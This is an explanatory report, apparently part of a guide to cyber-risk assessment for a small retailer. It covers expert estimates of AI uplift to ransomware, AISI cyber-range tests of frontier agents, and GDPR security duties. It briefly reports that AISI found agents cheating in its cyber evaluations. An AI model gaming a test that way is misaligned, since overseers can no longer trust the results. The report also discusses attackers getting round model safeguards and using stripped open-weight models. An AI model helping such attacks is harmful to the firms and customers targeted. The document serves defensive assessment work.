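The score B is meant to represent ability that the steps share. In the Bayesian network, it has an arrow to each tactic that AI might affect, so a more capable AI raises many probabilities at once. This improves on treating the steps as unrelated. But the results were produced with the score fixed at one level for all attackers. A fixed score can't explain why one group passes every step and another fails at the first, since both have the same AI.

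Other common causes remain. Some groups are more skilled than others, and several experts thought that AI would mainly help the weaker ones. Victims also differ. The paper gives the same partial reason for the high chances of gaining rights and of moving through the network, which is that small firms often fail to divide their networks into separate parts. An attacker who finds an undivided network has an advantage at both steps, whatever the AI's score. If the experts' conditional estimates are good, they already include this effect, and the overall 6.4% can still be right. But the paper acknowledges that its model can't be used to calculate the chance of success at one tactic given success at another, so the retailer couldn't use it to judge how dangerous a half-finished intrusion is.

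The paper also acknowledges that experts have difficulty giving one probability per tactic, because an attacker may use a tactic several times. Suppose an attack requires three moves between machines and the first has an 80% chance of success. If each later move also has an 80% chance, regardless of earlier successes, the chance of making all three is 51%. If a method that has worked once works again 95% of the time, the chance is 72%. An expert has to guess how many moves there will be and do this calculation mentally.

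The model also simplifies by treating each tactic as either a complete success or a complete failure. In reality, an intruder may get in but leave traces that make a later step harder. An attack can also do serious harm without succeeding by the model's definition. With the baseline figures, ten groups make 2,000 attempts a year and extract data in about 160 of them, but fail to encrypt the files in 32 of those. The model counts those 32 as failures, even though criminals now have the victims' data.

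### Nine experts and five simulated ones

To estimate uplift, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to judge how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test tasks up to a certain difficulty. For every factor and level of AI, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by people with a record of accurate forecasting, and estimated again.

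The small-firm ransomware scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each of the nine experts, who did no other scenario. Some answers were odd. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, although AI was supposed to help the attacker. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

The workshop's arguments are at least as informative as its numbers. Some experts thought AI would bring in few new ransomware groups because the main obstacle is getting accepted by a criminal operation. LockBit, one such operation, had asked its affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could use old, freely available ransomware code. Sceptics said that success in gaining access rights depends mostly on how the victim has set up its systems, while others expected AI to make this step much faster.

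Simulated experts also estimated the same factors for all nine scenarios. These experts were the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in five professional roles, such as malware analyst and defensive specialist. On the one scenario that human experts also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI, which makes no sense when that AI can do everything the weaker one can.

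The model combines the experts' estimates by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. The results form a range instead of a single number. Using one expert for each draw matters because someone who expects AI to help with one factor may expect it to help with the others too.

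### How much AI adds

The simulated experts' most likely values for the small-firm scenario allow a rough comparison with the baseline. "Saturated" here means an AI that can solve all the test tasks the authors selected:

| | No useful AI | Best AI of October 2025 | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
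| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Total damage per year | About $100 million | About $260 million | About $590 million |

Most of the first increase comes from a higher chance of success. Each tactic becomes at most 25% more likely to succeed, but these gains multiply, so the whole chain becomes 70% more likely to succeed.

The totals in the table come from multiplying the most likely values. The paper calculates its baseline this way but warns against combining uncertain estimates like this. Its simulation gives a much better idea of the uncertainty. For the best AI of October 2025, the simulation's 5th and 95th percentiles are $9 million and $1.75 billion, about a 200-fold range. Its most common result, $103 million, is almost the same as the baseline, but the baseline comes from a single multiplication, so the two aren't comparable and their similarity doesn't show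 that AI adds nothing.

The human experts expected much more uplift than the simulated experts, and their estimates of the total increase were sometimes over ten times as high. The two groups roughly agreed about probabilities, so they disagreed mainly about the number of attacks and the cost of each. Nobody knows which group's estimates are more accurate.

Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI of October 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and decreased it in the other two, state spying and ransomware against large companies. One possible explanation, given in the simulated experts' responses, is that AI tools might hinder people who are already skilled. But the simulated experts' estimates also tended to replace wide, skewed baseline ranges with narrow, symmetric ones, which lowers the average whether or not AI hinders anyone. The method may therefore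 account for part of both decreases.

None of the four factors dominated in every scenario. The paper is also inconsistent about which tactics gain most from AI. Its summary lists three (running code, encryption and other damage, and gaining initial access), but its detailed results add gaining higher privileges and moving through the network. The pattern varied so much between scenarios that the retailer shouldn't choose its defences from either list. The difference by company size is more relevant to the retailer. AI increased successful attacks on small companies considerably, but on large ones only modestly. The results gave no clear sign that ransomware groups would use AI to move on to bigger victims.

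The models also leave out how people react. In comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post that presents the work, a critic pointed out that attacks could multiply if they became very profitable, and that victims who lost a lot of money would improve their defences. The critic thought asking experts directly for the total damage would be more accurate. A member of the SaferAI team conceded that the models treat all their parameters as independent, but replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may imagine different scenarios when asked a broad one. The team hopes to try both approaches and use one to correct the other. That seems sensible, because a direct estimate can take reactions into account but doesn't show which factor an expert is worried about.

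### When the benchmarks run out

The whole calculation depends on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions and rates each one's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 real software systems and 40 flaws whose finders were paid between $10 and $30,485. An AI agent can try to detect, exploit or repair each flaw.

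In October 2025, the authors put the best scores at 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The BountyBench score is for detecting flaws, with up to three attempts. In the same tests, the best agent at exploiting flaws succeeded 67.5% of the time. The authors chose detection because it is the hardest task and, in their view, the most relevant. But the attackers in the ransomware scenario exploit known flaws, so the exploitation score seems at least as relevant.

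Scores on Cybench have since reached the maximum. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 puzzles it was given in each of ten trials, and said the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the best models. Progress on BountyBench is harder to track because Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* data page lists only ten agents and has results for just 28% of agent-task combinations. The best published detection score still appears to be 12.5%, probably more because few people have run the test than because of the limits of AI.

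In the ransomware model, Cybench determines the uplift for moving through the network, encryption, the ransom and the recovery cost. BountyBench determines it for getting in, running code, gaining privileges, and the numbers of groups and attempts. Raising only the Cybench factors to their saturated values increases the model's total from about $260 million to about $280 million, a 7% rise for a period in which AI models became far better at hacking. If BountyBench were saturated too, the total would reach $590 million, and no later improvement in AI could raise it.

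A maximum score can also hide large differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that many early comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 used nearly saturated benchmarks, so the two looked similar. Newer, harder tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better at turning flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, and Anthropic's next version was modestly better.

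The SaferAI team member said that relying on two benchmarks was probably the approach's main limitation, and that the team was adding other evidence, such as incident records and tests on whole simulated networks. The existing estimates are no longer a good guide to AI at its present level, but they could still be useful as a record of what experts expected from AI at particular levels.

The assumption that every attacker has unrestricted use of the best AI works in the opposite direction, since Anthropic at first made Mythos Preview available only to selected partners. The paper suggests multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets access, but leaves this factor out of the model because people could still get round the safeguards of leading models. An assessor who updates the scores should therefore check which models criminals can use.

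### DeepMind's search for the costly stages

The bottleneck framework by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind uses the same kind of evidence to identify which stages of an attack to watch, but does not produce a total in dollars. It compares AI's performance in safety tests with experts' estimates of what each stage costs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, similarly advises companies to identify the bottlenecks where AI would help attackers most.

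Murray and colleagues took DeepMind's seven kinds of attack as a starting point for their scenarios. They found that some, such as phishing (sending deceptive messages), were only one step of an attack, so they had to expand these into complete chains.

Both approaches apply to the ransomware model, and they point to different steps. Running malicious code is the least likely of the nine tactics to succeed. If AI made it certain to succeed, the chance of a successful attack would double from 6.4% to 12.8%. If AI made gathering the data certain, the chance would rise only to 7.1%. Running code, getting into the network and moving through it have the most room for uplift when judged by probability.

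The steps that take the most staff time contribute most to an attack's cost. According to Murray and colleagues, a completed attack takes about ten days of one person's work. Much of that time goes to gaining privileges, moving through the network, finding backups and negotiating, because criminals have already automated the copying and encryption. An AI agent that did this slow work no better than a person would leave every probability unchanged, but it could still let a group attack far more firms.

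The average attempt takes only about five days of work because many fail early. Six people working on attacks would therefore have time for six attempts a week, but the model uses three because a small group would struggle to manage more. If an agent cut the work to one day per attempt, they would have time for thirty a week.

The simulated experts' estimates nevertheless rose only from 200 attempts a year to 215, and to 250 for a saturated AI. The reasons given were that more attacks would attract police attention and require more infrastructure. The human experts were divided: some pointed out that AI could drastically shorten the most time-consuming technical work, while others doubted that criminals would want to take the extra risk. A cost estimate can't show whether criminals would accept more risk, but an 8% rise seems small for the factor that lower labour costs affect most directly.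 An assessor who uses this model should try much higher numbers of attempts before relying on its total.

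## What AI agents achieved on simulated company networks

SaferAI's experts had to guess how much AI would help at each step of an attack. Researchers can measure some of this on a cyber range, a simulated network of computers, services and weaknesses that an AI agent can attack without harming anyone. The agent gets a starting point and a goal, such as copying a protected database, and has to complete every step in between. Researchers record which steps it completes, how long it takes and how much computing it uses.

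### Why single-skill tests aren't enough

Many tests of AI hacking cover one skill at a time. In a "capture the flag" task, for example, an agent exploits a weakness in a single target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes both tasks like this and cyber ranges, where an agent must also plan and combine actions across several machines. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) cites CAIBench's results as evidence that success on isolated tasks does not reliably predict success in a whole attack.

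In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both ways. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level single-skill tasks. If an assessor took that as the chance of passing each of 32 independent steps, the chance of completing them all would be

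0.73³² ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 24,000. On a range with 32 steps, the model completed all of them in 3 attempts out of 10.

Single-skill scores can underestimate how well an agent would carry out a multi-step attack, because most steps are probably easier than an expert-level task and the agent can try again when something fails. They can also overestimate it, because an agent may solve every puzzle separately and still lose track of a long attack. Tests on a simulated network include all of these effects, so no one has to estimate them.

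### The Last Ones

The 32-step range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take it over. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes nine milestones that group the 32 steps and let researchers compare runs that end at different points.

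In early 2026, AISI published a study of seven language models on two ranges that it had built, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Cooling Tower includes operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery. AISI limits each run by the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. On The Last Ones, it gave the oldest models up to 10 million tokens per run and newer ones up to 100 million. Before Mythos Preview, no model had completed either range. The best earlier model on The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps over ten runs.

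Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April and was the first model to finish. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished twice as often and also completed Cooling Tower.

| Range | Reported in 2026 | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
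| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Success rates measured over ten runs are imprecise. Three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate, and six in ten give 26% to 88%. Twelve successes in twelve runs give a narrower interval of 74% to 100%.

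### Zero Energy

AISI built harder ranges after April, in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest is Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

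AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra completed only eleven runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

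GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both cost roughly $10 an hour, so the newer model was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the agents extra access. A perfect success rate with that access doesn't show how often the agents would have succeeded without it.

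Even so, the result should worry anyone who relies on a security assessment. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network that had been through threat modelling and a security design review. In that work, specialists had already looked for ways an attacker might get through, with more time and expertise than the furniture retailer could afford, but the agents still found a path.

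### Do runs stop at the same step?

If most of an agent's runs fail at the same step, that step is probably a bottleneck, and defenders can concentrate on it. Failures scattered across the attack are better explained by bad luck, which an attacker can overcome by running the agent again.

The April results for The Last Ones allow a rough check. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, or about 220 steps altogether. The three complete runs account for 96 of these, so the other seven averaged about 18. Now suppose that every step was equally hard and every failure was pure chance. For three runs in ten to finish, the agent would have to pass each step with probability

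0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963,

and the runs that failed would complete about 12 steps on average. The real ones got further, which suggests that the difficulty was concentrated in the later steps. But seven runs are too few to be sure, and their average doesn't show whether they all stopped near step 18 or anywhere between step 5 and step 31.

Other models' results hint more strongly at a bottleneck. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). On average, it kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI notes that the model may have lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or been unable to sustain a long attack, and that progress curves can't distinguish the two.

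If an agent fails because it lacks a skill, the retailer should strengthen the controls that require that skill to bypass, but if it loses its way in long attacks, adding any step would help, even an easy one. Neither protection is likely to last long, since Mythos Preview finished the same range two months before GLM-5.2 came out.

When a model gets stuck at one step of an attack, the test also can't show how well it would handle the later steps. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version got past that part and finished three runs in ten.

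The models' results on Zero Energy differ too much for luck to be a likely explanation. A few more runs would probably not have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, though the number of completed runs doesn't show whether it lacked one ability or several.

### What a larger budget buys

Models completed more steps on The Last Ones when AISI gave them more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million. AISI expects that it would improve further with a larger budget, and that recent models gain the most from larger budgets. A test with a small token budget can therefore make a model look much less dangerous than it would be if an attacker were willing to pay for more tokens.

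The runs were inexpensive. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on average than the other three models, but an attacker could buy about 70 of its runs for the price of one Opus run. If each of those runs had a 5% chance of finishing, a completed attack would cost about $24 on average, but if they all stop at the same step, the extra runs would not help.

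Attackers can also divide the work between models. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a test in which one AI model built on another model's progress, which saved time and money. An attacker could use a cheap model for the easy steps and pay for a better one only at the bottleneck. GLM-5.2 would suit the easy steps, since it reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model.

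An assessor needs to know the cost of a completed chain, which is the cost per run divided by the share of runs that succeed. A model that cost $85 per run and finished 3 runs in 10 would cost $283 per success, assuming that failed runs cost as much as successful ones. If it finished 6 in 10, it would cost $142 per success. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on Zero Energy, so its median cost of $168 is a reasonable estimate, though a few unusually long runs could make the average higher.

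### From range results to the retailer's attack tree

In the retailer's attack tree, finding a flaw originally cost $40,000, and the three steps after it cost $50,000 together. The ranges did not measure the cost of the first step because the agents began with access. If the assessor keeps the $40,000 and replaces the $50,000 with the $168 cost of a Zero Energy run, the technical route costs $40,168 instead of $90,000. That is less than the $50,000 bribe and less than the total in the earlier bottleneck scenario, which used a guess of $5,000 for the three later steps.

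The $168 covers only the model, not the operator's time, the equipment, the risk of arrest or whatever an attacker must pay for a model without safeguards. Even if these cost 20 times as much as the model, the three steps would still cost under $4,000.

The assessor could price each step separately by counting the tokens an agent uses between one milestone and the next. At Opus 4.6's price, 10 million tokens would add $8.50 to the cost of a leaf.

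Milestones also provide the conditional probabilities needed for the retailer's four-step calculation. Suppose eight out of ten runs gain extra rights, six of those eight reach the database, and all six extract the data. The probabilities are 0.8, 0.75 and 1, and their product, 0.6, equals the share of runs that finish.

The retailer can then combine them with its own estimate of the chance that an attacker gets in. In the earlier table of 10,000 attackers, 2,000 found a flaw and 658 of those stole the data. If all 2,000 had an agent as reliable on the retailer's network as GPT-6.2 Astra was on Zero Energy, nearly all of them would succeed, and the overall chance of a theft would rise from 6.6% to almost 20%. If only a tenth of them had such an agent and the rest always failed, the chance would be 2%. The overall chance therefore depends on how many attackers have such an agent, which a range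 can't measure.

The assessor should find out what counted as a success before using any of these numbers. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations. An agent that reaches the goal through a fault in the test hasn't shown that it could do the same on a real network.

### Defenders who respond

The agents on AISI's ranges could set off alarms without consequences. On a real network, an agent might have to work more slowly to avoid detection, or lose its access partway through the attack.

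Both Astra models had median times on Zero Energy shorter than the three days the retailer's staff usually need to remove an intruder. A 15.4-hour run that started when the office closed at 5 p.m. would end before 8.30 the next morning. The retailer would need monitoring that works at night and can disconnect a machine without waiting for a person.

Researchers have begun to add AI defenders to simulated networks. In one set of 20 experiments, attackers faced both defensive software and an AI defender. They compromised between 2 and 12 machines in all ten attempts on a company network, while all ten attempts on a military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Changing the type of attacker or the defending model did not change this pattern. In a separate set of scenarios, defending agents cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55%, and stopped them completely on several networks.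 A smaller model that an organisation could run on its own computers did as well as a leading one in several of these scenarios, which is encouraging for a firm of sixty people.

These results make it hard to justify reducing success rates by a fixed proportion to account for active defence. An assessor who halved every rate would have been far too optimistic about the company network and too pessimistic about the military one. With only two networks, it is also unclear which of their many differences caused the results to differ. AISI said in May that it would add active defences to its tests, and RAND recommends the same for evaluations generally.

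### One network is not all networks

Repeating a test on one network measures how reliably an agent performs on that network, but it doesn't show how many other networks the agent could break into.

The measured gap between two models can depend heavily on the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% on a test of complete attacks, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy ranked the models in the same order, but GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero. An assessor who saw only the Zero Energy results would probably have overestimated GPT-6 Astra and underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol.

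The retailer's network differs from both AISI ranges in ways that could make it harder or easier to attack. It may have an old stock system that no model has encountered, which could hinder an agent. But an error report contains a maintenance login, two servers share a password, and nobody has spent five months securing the network. The Last Ones is probably the closer match, and AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems of that kind once it had access. The most useful test would be to run a capable agent, with permission, on a copy of the retailer's network.

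### Which attackers can use the strongest models

With their safeguards on, the models that solved Zero Energy refuse many of the requests an attacker would make. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that, in the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The assessor shouldn't multiply a range's success rate by 8.5%. An attack needs the model's help many times, which could make the chance of completing one much lower. But a trick that works once may keep working, in which case refusals at different steps wouldn't be independent. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so an attacker who keeps trying may lose access altogether.

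Attackers can avoid this problem by using open-weight models, because they can remove the safeguards and no company can close their accounts. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC already sees attackers using such models, along with illegally resold access to other models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, models that anyone can download will match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the largest recent jumps, so it could take longer.

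NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) states that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", which gives the retailer a reason to reopen its assessment now. The retailer should also repeat the assessment as soon as an open-weight model completes a range like Zero Energy, because its estimate of how many attackers have a capable agent will then be out of date.

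## The GDPR's security duty and the Bulgarian tax agency ruling

Whether the furniture retailer has a legal duty to reopen its assessment depends mainly on Article 32 of the GDPR. The article requires a controller to take technical and organisational measures that give "a level of security appropriate to the risk". When choosing them, the controller must consider the state of the art (roughly, how good the available protection is), what the measures would cost, what data it processes and why, and how likely and severe the harm to people would be. The UK GDPR's *Article 32 Security of processing* has almost the same wording.

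The article lists four examples of measures: encrypting data or replacing names with codes, keeping systems secure and available, being able to restore data after an incident, and regularly testing whether the protection works. None is compulsory in every case. Regular testing is especially relevant when attacks are becoming easier to carry out, because a control that passed a test two years ago may fail against an AI agent today.

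### Risk to the customers, not to the retailer

Article 32 refers to the risk to "the rights and freedoms of natural persons", meaning the people whose data the retailer holds. The retailer can use its own expected loss from a database theft, €60,000 a year, to decide how much to spend protecting itself, but that figure excludes harm to those people.

Suppose that after a theft, one customer in a hundred loses €500 to a fraudster who knows what they bought and where they live. Those 2,000 customers would lose €1 million in total, which adds €20,000 a year to the expected loss if the annual chance of theft is 2%. A control that prevented the theft and cost €70,000 a year would be a bad investment if only the retailer's losses counted, but a good one if the customers' losses were included. The GDPR doesn't require such calculations, and they leave out some of the worst harm. A customer hiding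 from a violent former partner could be in danger if her address appeared online, and there is no obvious way to express that harm in euros.

Articles 5 and 24 affect how Article 32 works in practice. Article 5(1)(f) makes appropriate security one of the basic principles of data protection, and Article 5(2) requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it follows those principles. Article 24 requires the controller to review and update its measures "where necessary".

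Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) only for processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Before the processing starts, the controller must describe it, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the measures against them. The retailer may not need a DPIA because, although it holds data on a large scale, which European guidance lists as one sign of high risk, records of garden furniture sales are less sensitive than health records. It must still meet Article 32, and a DPIA would help it show how it chose its measures.

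### A DPIA by the French method

The GDPR doesn't prescribe a method for a DPIA. CNIL, the French data protection authority, offers a detailed method for what it calls a privacy impact assessment (PIA). Its *PIA, methodology* (2015) predates the GDPR, but CNIL published new editions of the accompanying forms and catalogues in 2018.

CNIL treats a risk as a scenario in which a risk source (a person or a non-human cause) exploits a weakness in a supporting asset (something the data depend on) and causes a feared event. The three feared events are what CNIL calls illegitimate access to data, unwanted changes to data, and the disappearance of data. The retailer would assess all three, but the theft of its database is a case of illegitimate access.

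The assessor first estimates severity. CNIL's *PIA, knowledge bases* (2018) has a four-level scale based on what the people in the data would suffer:

| Level | What people would face | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | A few inconveniences, easily overcome | Junk mail |
| 2. Limited | Significant inconveniences, overcome with some difficulty | Unexpected bank charges |
| 3. Significant | Serious consequences, overcome with real difficulty | Losing money to fraud |
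| 4. Maximum | Consequences they may never overcome | Death, or permanent loss of health |

A theft might mean junk mail for most of the retailer's customers, but it could mean fraud for some, so level 3 seems reasonable. The customer in hiding might justify level 4. An assessor can adjust the level for factors such as how easily the data identify people. CNIL's list of factors doesn't include the number of people the event would affect, so the retailer should record it separately.

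Next, the assessor lists the risk sources and describes their abilities. CNIL's examples range from trainees and former employees to competitors, criminal organisations and floods. This step is a good place to record that some criminals now have AI agents. CNIL warned in 2015 that risk sources were becoming more capable, partly because of "powerful tools easily found on the Internet".

The supporting assets here are the web server, the internal server, the database server and their administrator. For each one, the assessor considers what could happen to it and how likely that is, given its weaknesses and the risk sources' abilities. The likelihood scale also has four levels, which CNIL illustrates with the theft of paper documents. Stealing them from a room with a badge reader and an access code doesn't seem possible (level 1). Stealing them from a room with only a badge reader seems difficult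 (level 2), from offices behind a reception desk it seems possible (level 3), and from a public lobby it seems extremely easy (level 4).

### Where the chain disappears

The retailer's three weaknesses were an error report that shows strangers a maintenance login, an order service with too many rights, and a password that opens two servers. An assessor could rate each weakness for outsiders in general, or only for an attacker who has already completed the previous step:

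| Threat | Any outsider | Attacker who has completed the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the login in the error report | 4. Maximum | 4. Maximum |
| Use it to take over the internal server | 2. Limited | 4. Maximum |
| Use the stored password to open the database | 2. Limited | 4. Maximum |

In the 2015 edition of CNIL's method, the likelihood of a risk equals the highest likelihood among the threats that could cause it. Suppose the assessor uses the ratings for any outsider and leaves out the error report because it contains no personal data. The highest remaining rating is 2, so the likelihood of the whole risk is "limited", although an outsider can carry out all three steps.

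Another assessor might include the error report and arrive at level 4. That level is correct, but the reasoning is wrong. The assessor would still rate the error report, and therefore the risk, at 4 even if the retailer closed the path by giving the database server its own password. The assessment would not count the cheapest and most useful repair as reducing the risk.

The solution is to enter the chain as one threat, such as "an outsider uses a leaked login to reach the customer database through the internal server". This threat would rate 4 before the password change and perhaps 2 afterwards. CNIL's definition of a risk as a scenario allows this, but its catalogue of threats doesn't encourage it. The catalogue lists tricking staff, collecting technical settings and raising privileges as examples in separate rows, although one attacker may do all three in an afternoon.

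The highest-likelihood rule suits threats that are alternatives, since any one of them is enough to cause the feared event. Even then, it can underestimate the likelihood, because an attacker with four ways into the office network usually has a better chance of getting in than the best one alone would give.

How an organisation divides the work can also hide an attack chain. In CNIL's 2015 scheme, the head of information security is responsible for studying the threats, while the data protection officer is responsible for the final risk levels and consults the head of security. If only the security team understands a chain, it may be lost between the two roles. The form in CNIL's *PIA, templates* (2018) has a single row for illegitimate access, with one cell for the main threats and one for likelihood. The assessor could describe the chain in the threats cell, but a manager who looks only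 at the summary chart would see a dot at "limited" or "maximum" without the steps of the attack.

CNIL's likelihood scale measures how feasible an attack is, not how many attackers will try it. If AI agents make a difficult chain easy, the level should rise. But a chain that was already extremely easy stays at level 4 even if automation makes it a hundred times cheaper to run, and the retailer may then face many more attempts. The retailer can account for this by writing an estimated number of attempts next to the level.

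### The European template of 2026 and changes to the GDPR

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities work together, adopted a common DPIA form for public consultation on 10 March 2026. In this form, the *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), organisations list each threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The retailer could describe the whole attack chain step by step in the column headed "How can it be materialised?"

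In the next table, the assessor has to give each risk one likelihood and one severity. The assessor also has to copy over the first column of the earlier table, which names the threat, but not the column that explains how it could happen. The chain can therefore get lost here too, unless the retailer attaches its attack tree or graph as an optional diagram. According to a footnote, a risk with very high severity may be unacceptable however unlikely it is, which gives some protection against false comfort from a low likelihood.

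The form also lists reasons for doing a DPIA. One is that the risks of existing high-risk processing have changed, with one box for a change in the processing itself and another for a change in its "organisational or societal context". More capable attackers presumably count as a change in societal context, but a firm that hasn't changed its own systems could easily leave both boxes empty.

Controllers don't have to use this template and may choose their own method of risk analysis, according to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency*. The consultation closed on 9 June. The EDPB (2026) expects every national authority to adopt the final version or make its own form compatible with it.

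The GDPR may also change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws proposed by the European Commission. The legal news site Lexgo reports that controllers would have to notify regulators of a breach only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. The Commission also wants to harmonise DPIAs. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the next stage was negotiation with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). If the notification rule changes, the retailer will have to judge quickly after a breach how much danger its customers are in, which is easier if it already has a good assessment.

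### The hack of the Bulgarian tax agency

On 15 July 2019, Bulgarian media revealed that somebody had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computer system and published personal data online. The breach affected more than 6 million people. Several hundred of them sued the agency, including a woman whom the courts call VB. She asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that criminals would misuse her data or that somebody might blackmail, assault or kidnap her.

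The agency produced documents to show that it had taken all the necessary precautions. It also argued that it couldn't be liable for a malicious attack by people who didn't work for it. In November 2020, the Administrative Court in Sofia dismissed VB's claim. The court reasoned that outsiders had carried out the hack, that VB had not proved that the agency's security was lacking, and that her fear did not entitle her to compensation.

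This put VB in a nearly impossible position, because she could not inspect the agency's servers or know which precautions it had taken. She appealed to Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court, which asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, how to interpret the GDPR. The Court of Justice answered on 14 December 2023 in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21). *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024) describes it as the first judgment to deal specifically with those requirements.

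### What the Court decided

A breach alone does not prove that a controller's security measures were inadequate. The Court of Justice of the EU noted that the GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk", which means managing risks rather than eliminating them. It also reasoned that if every breach automatically counted as a violation, controllers would have no chance to present their evidence, and the duty to demonstrate good security would be meaningless.

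The Court then told national judges to examine security measures concretely, in two stages:

1. Identify the risks of a breach and their possible consequences for people, taking into account how likely and how severe they are.
2. Decide whether the controller's measures were appropriate to those risks, given the state of the art, the costs, and the nature and purposes of the processing.

A controller has some discretion in choosing its measures, but judges must be able to review its reasoning. Judges have to look at what the measures were, how the controller applied them, and what effect they had in practice, not just at what the controller intended to do.

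The Court also placed the burden of proof on the controller, relying on the wording of the GDPR and two practical reasons. Controllers have a stronger incentive to prevent breaches if they must prove that their security was appropriate, and the right to compensation would lose much of its value if people like VB had to prove that it wasn't. Together with the first ruling, this means that a breach alone doesn't prove the retailer's security was inadequate, but the retailer could lose a compensation claim if it has no evidence that its security was appropriate.

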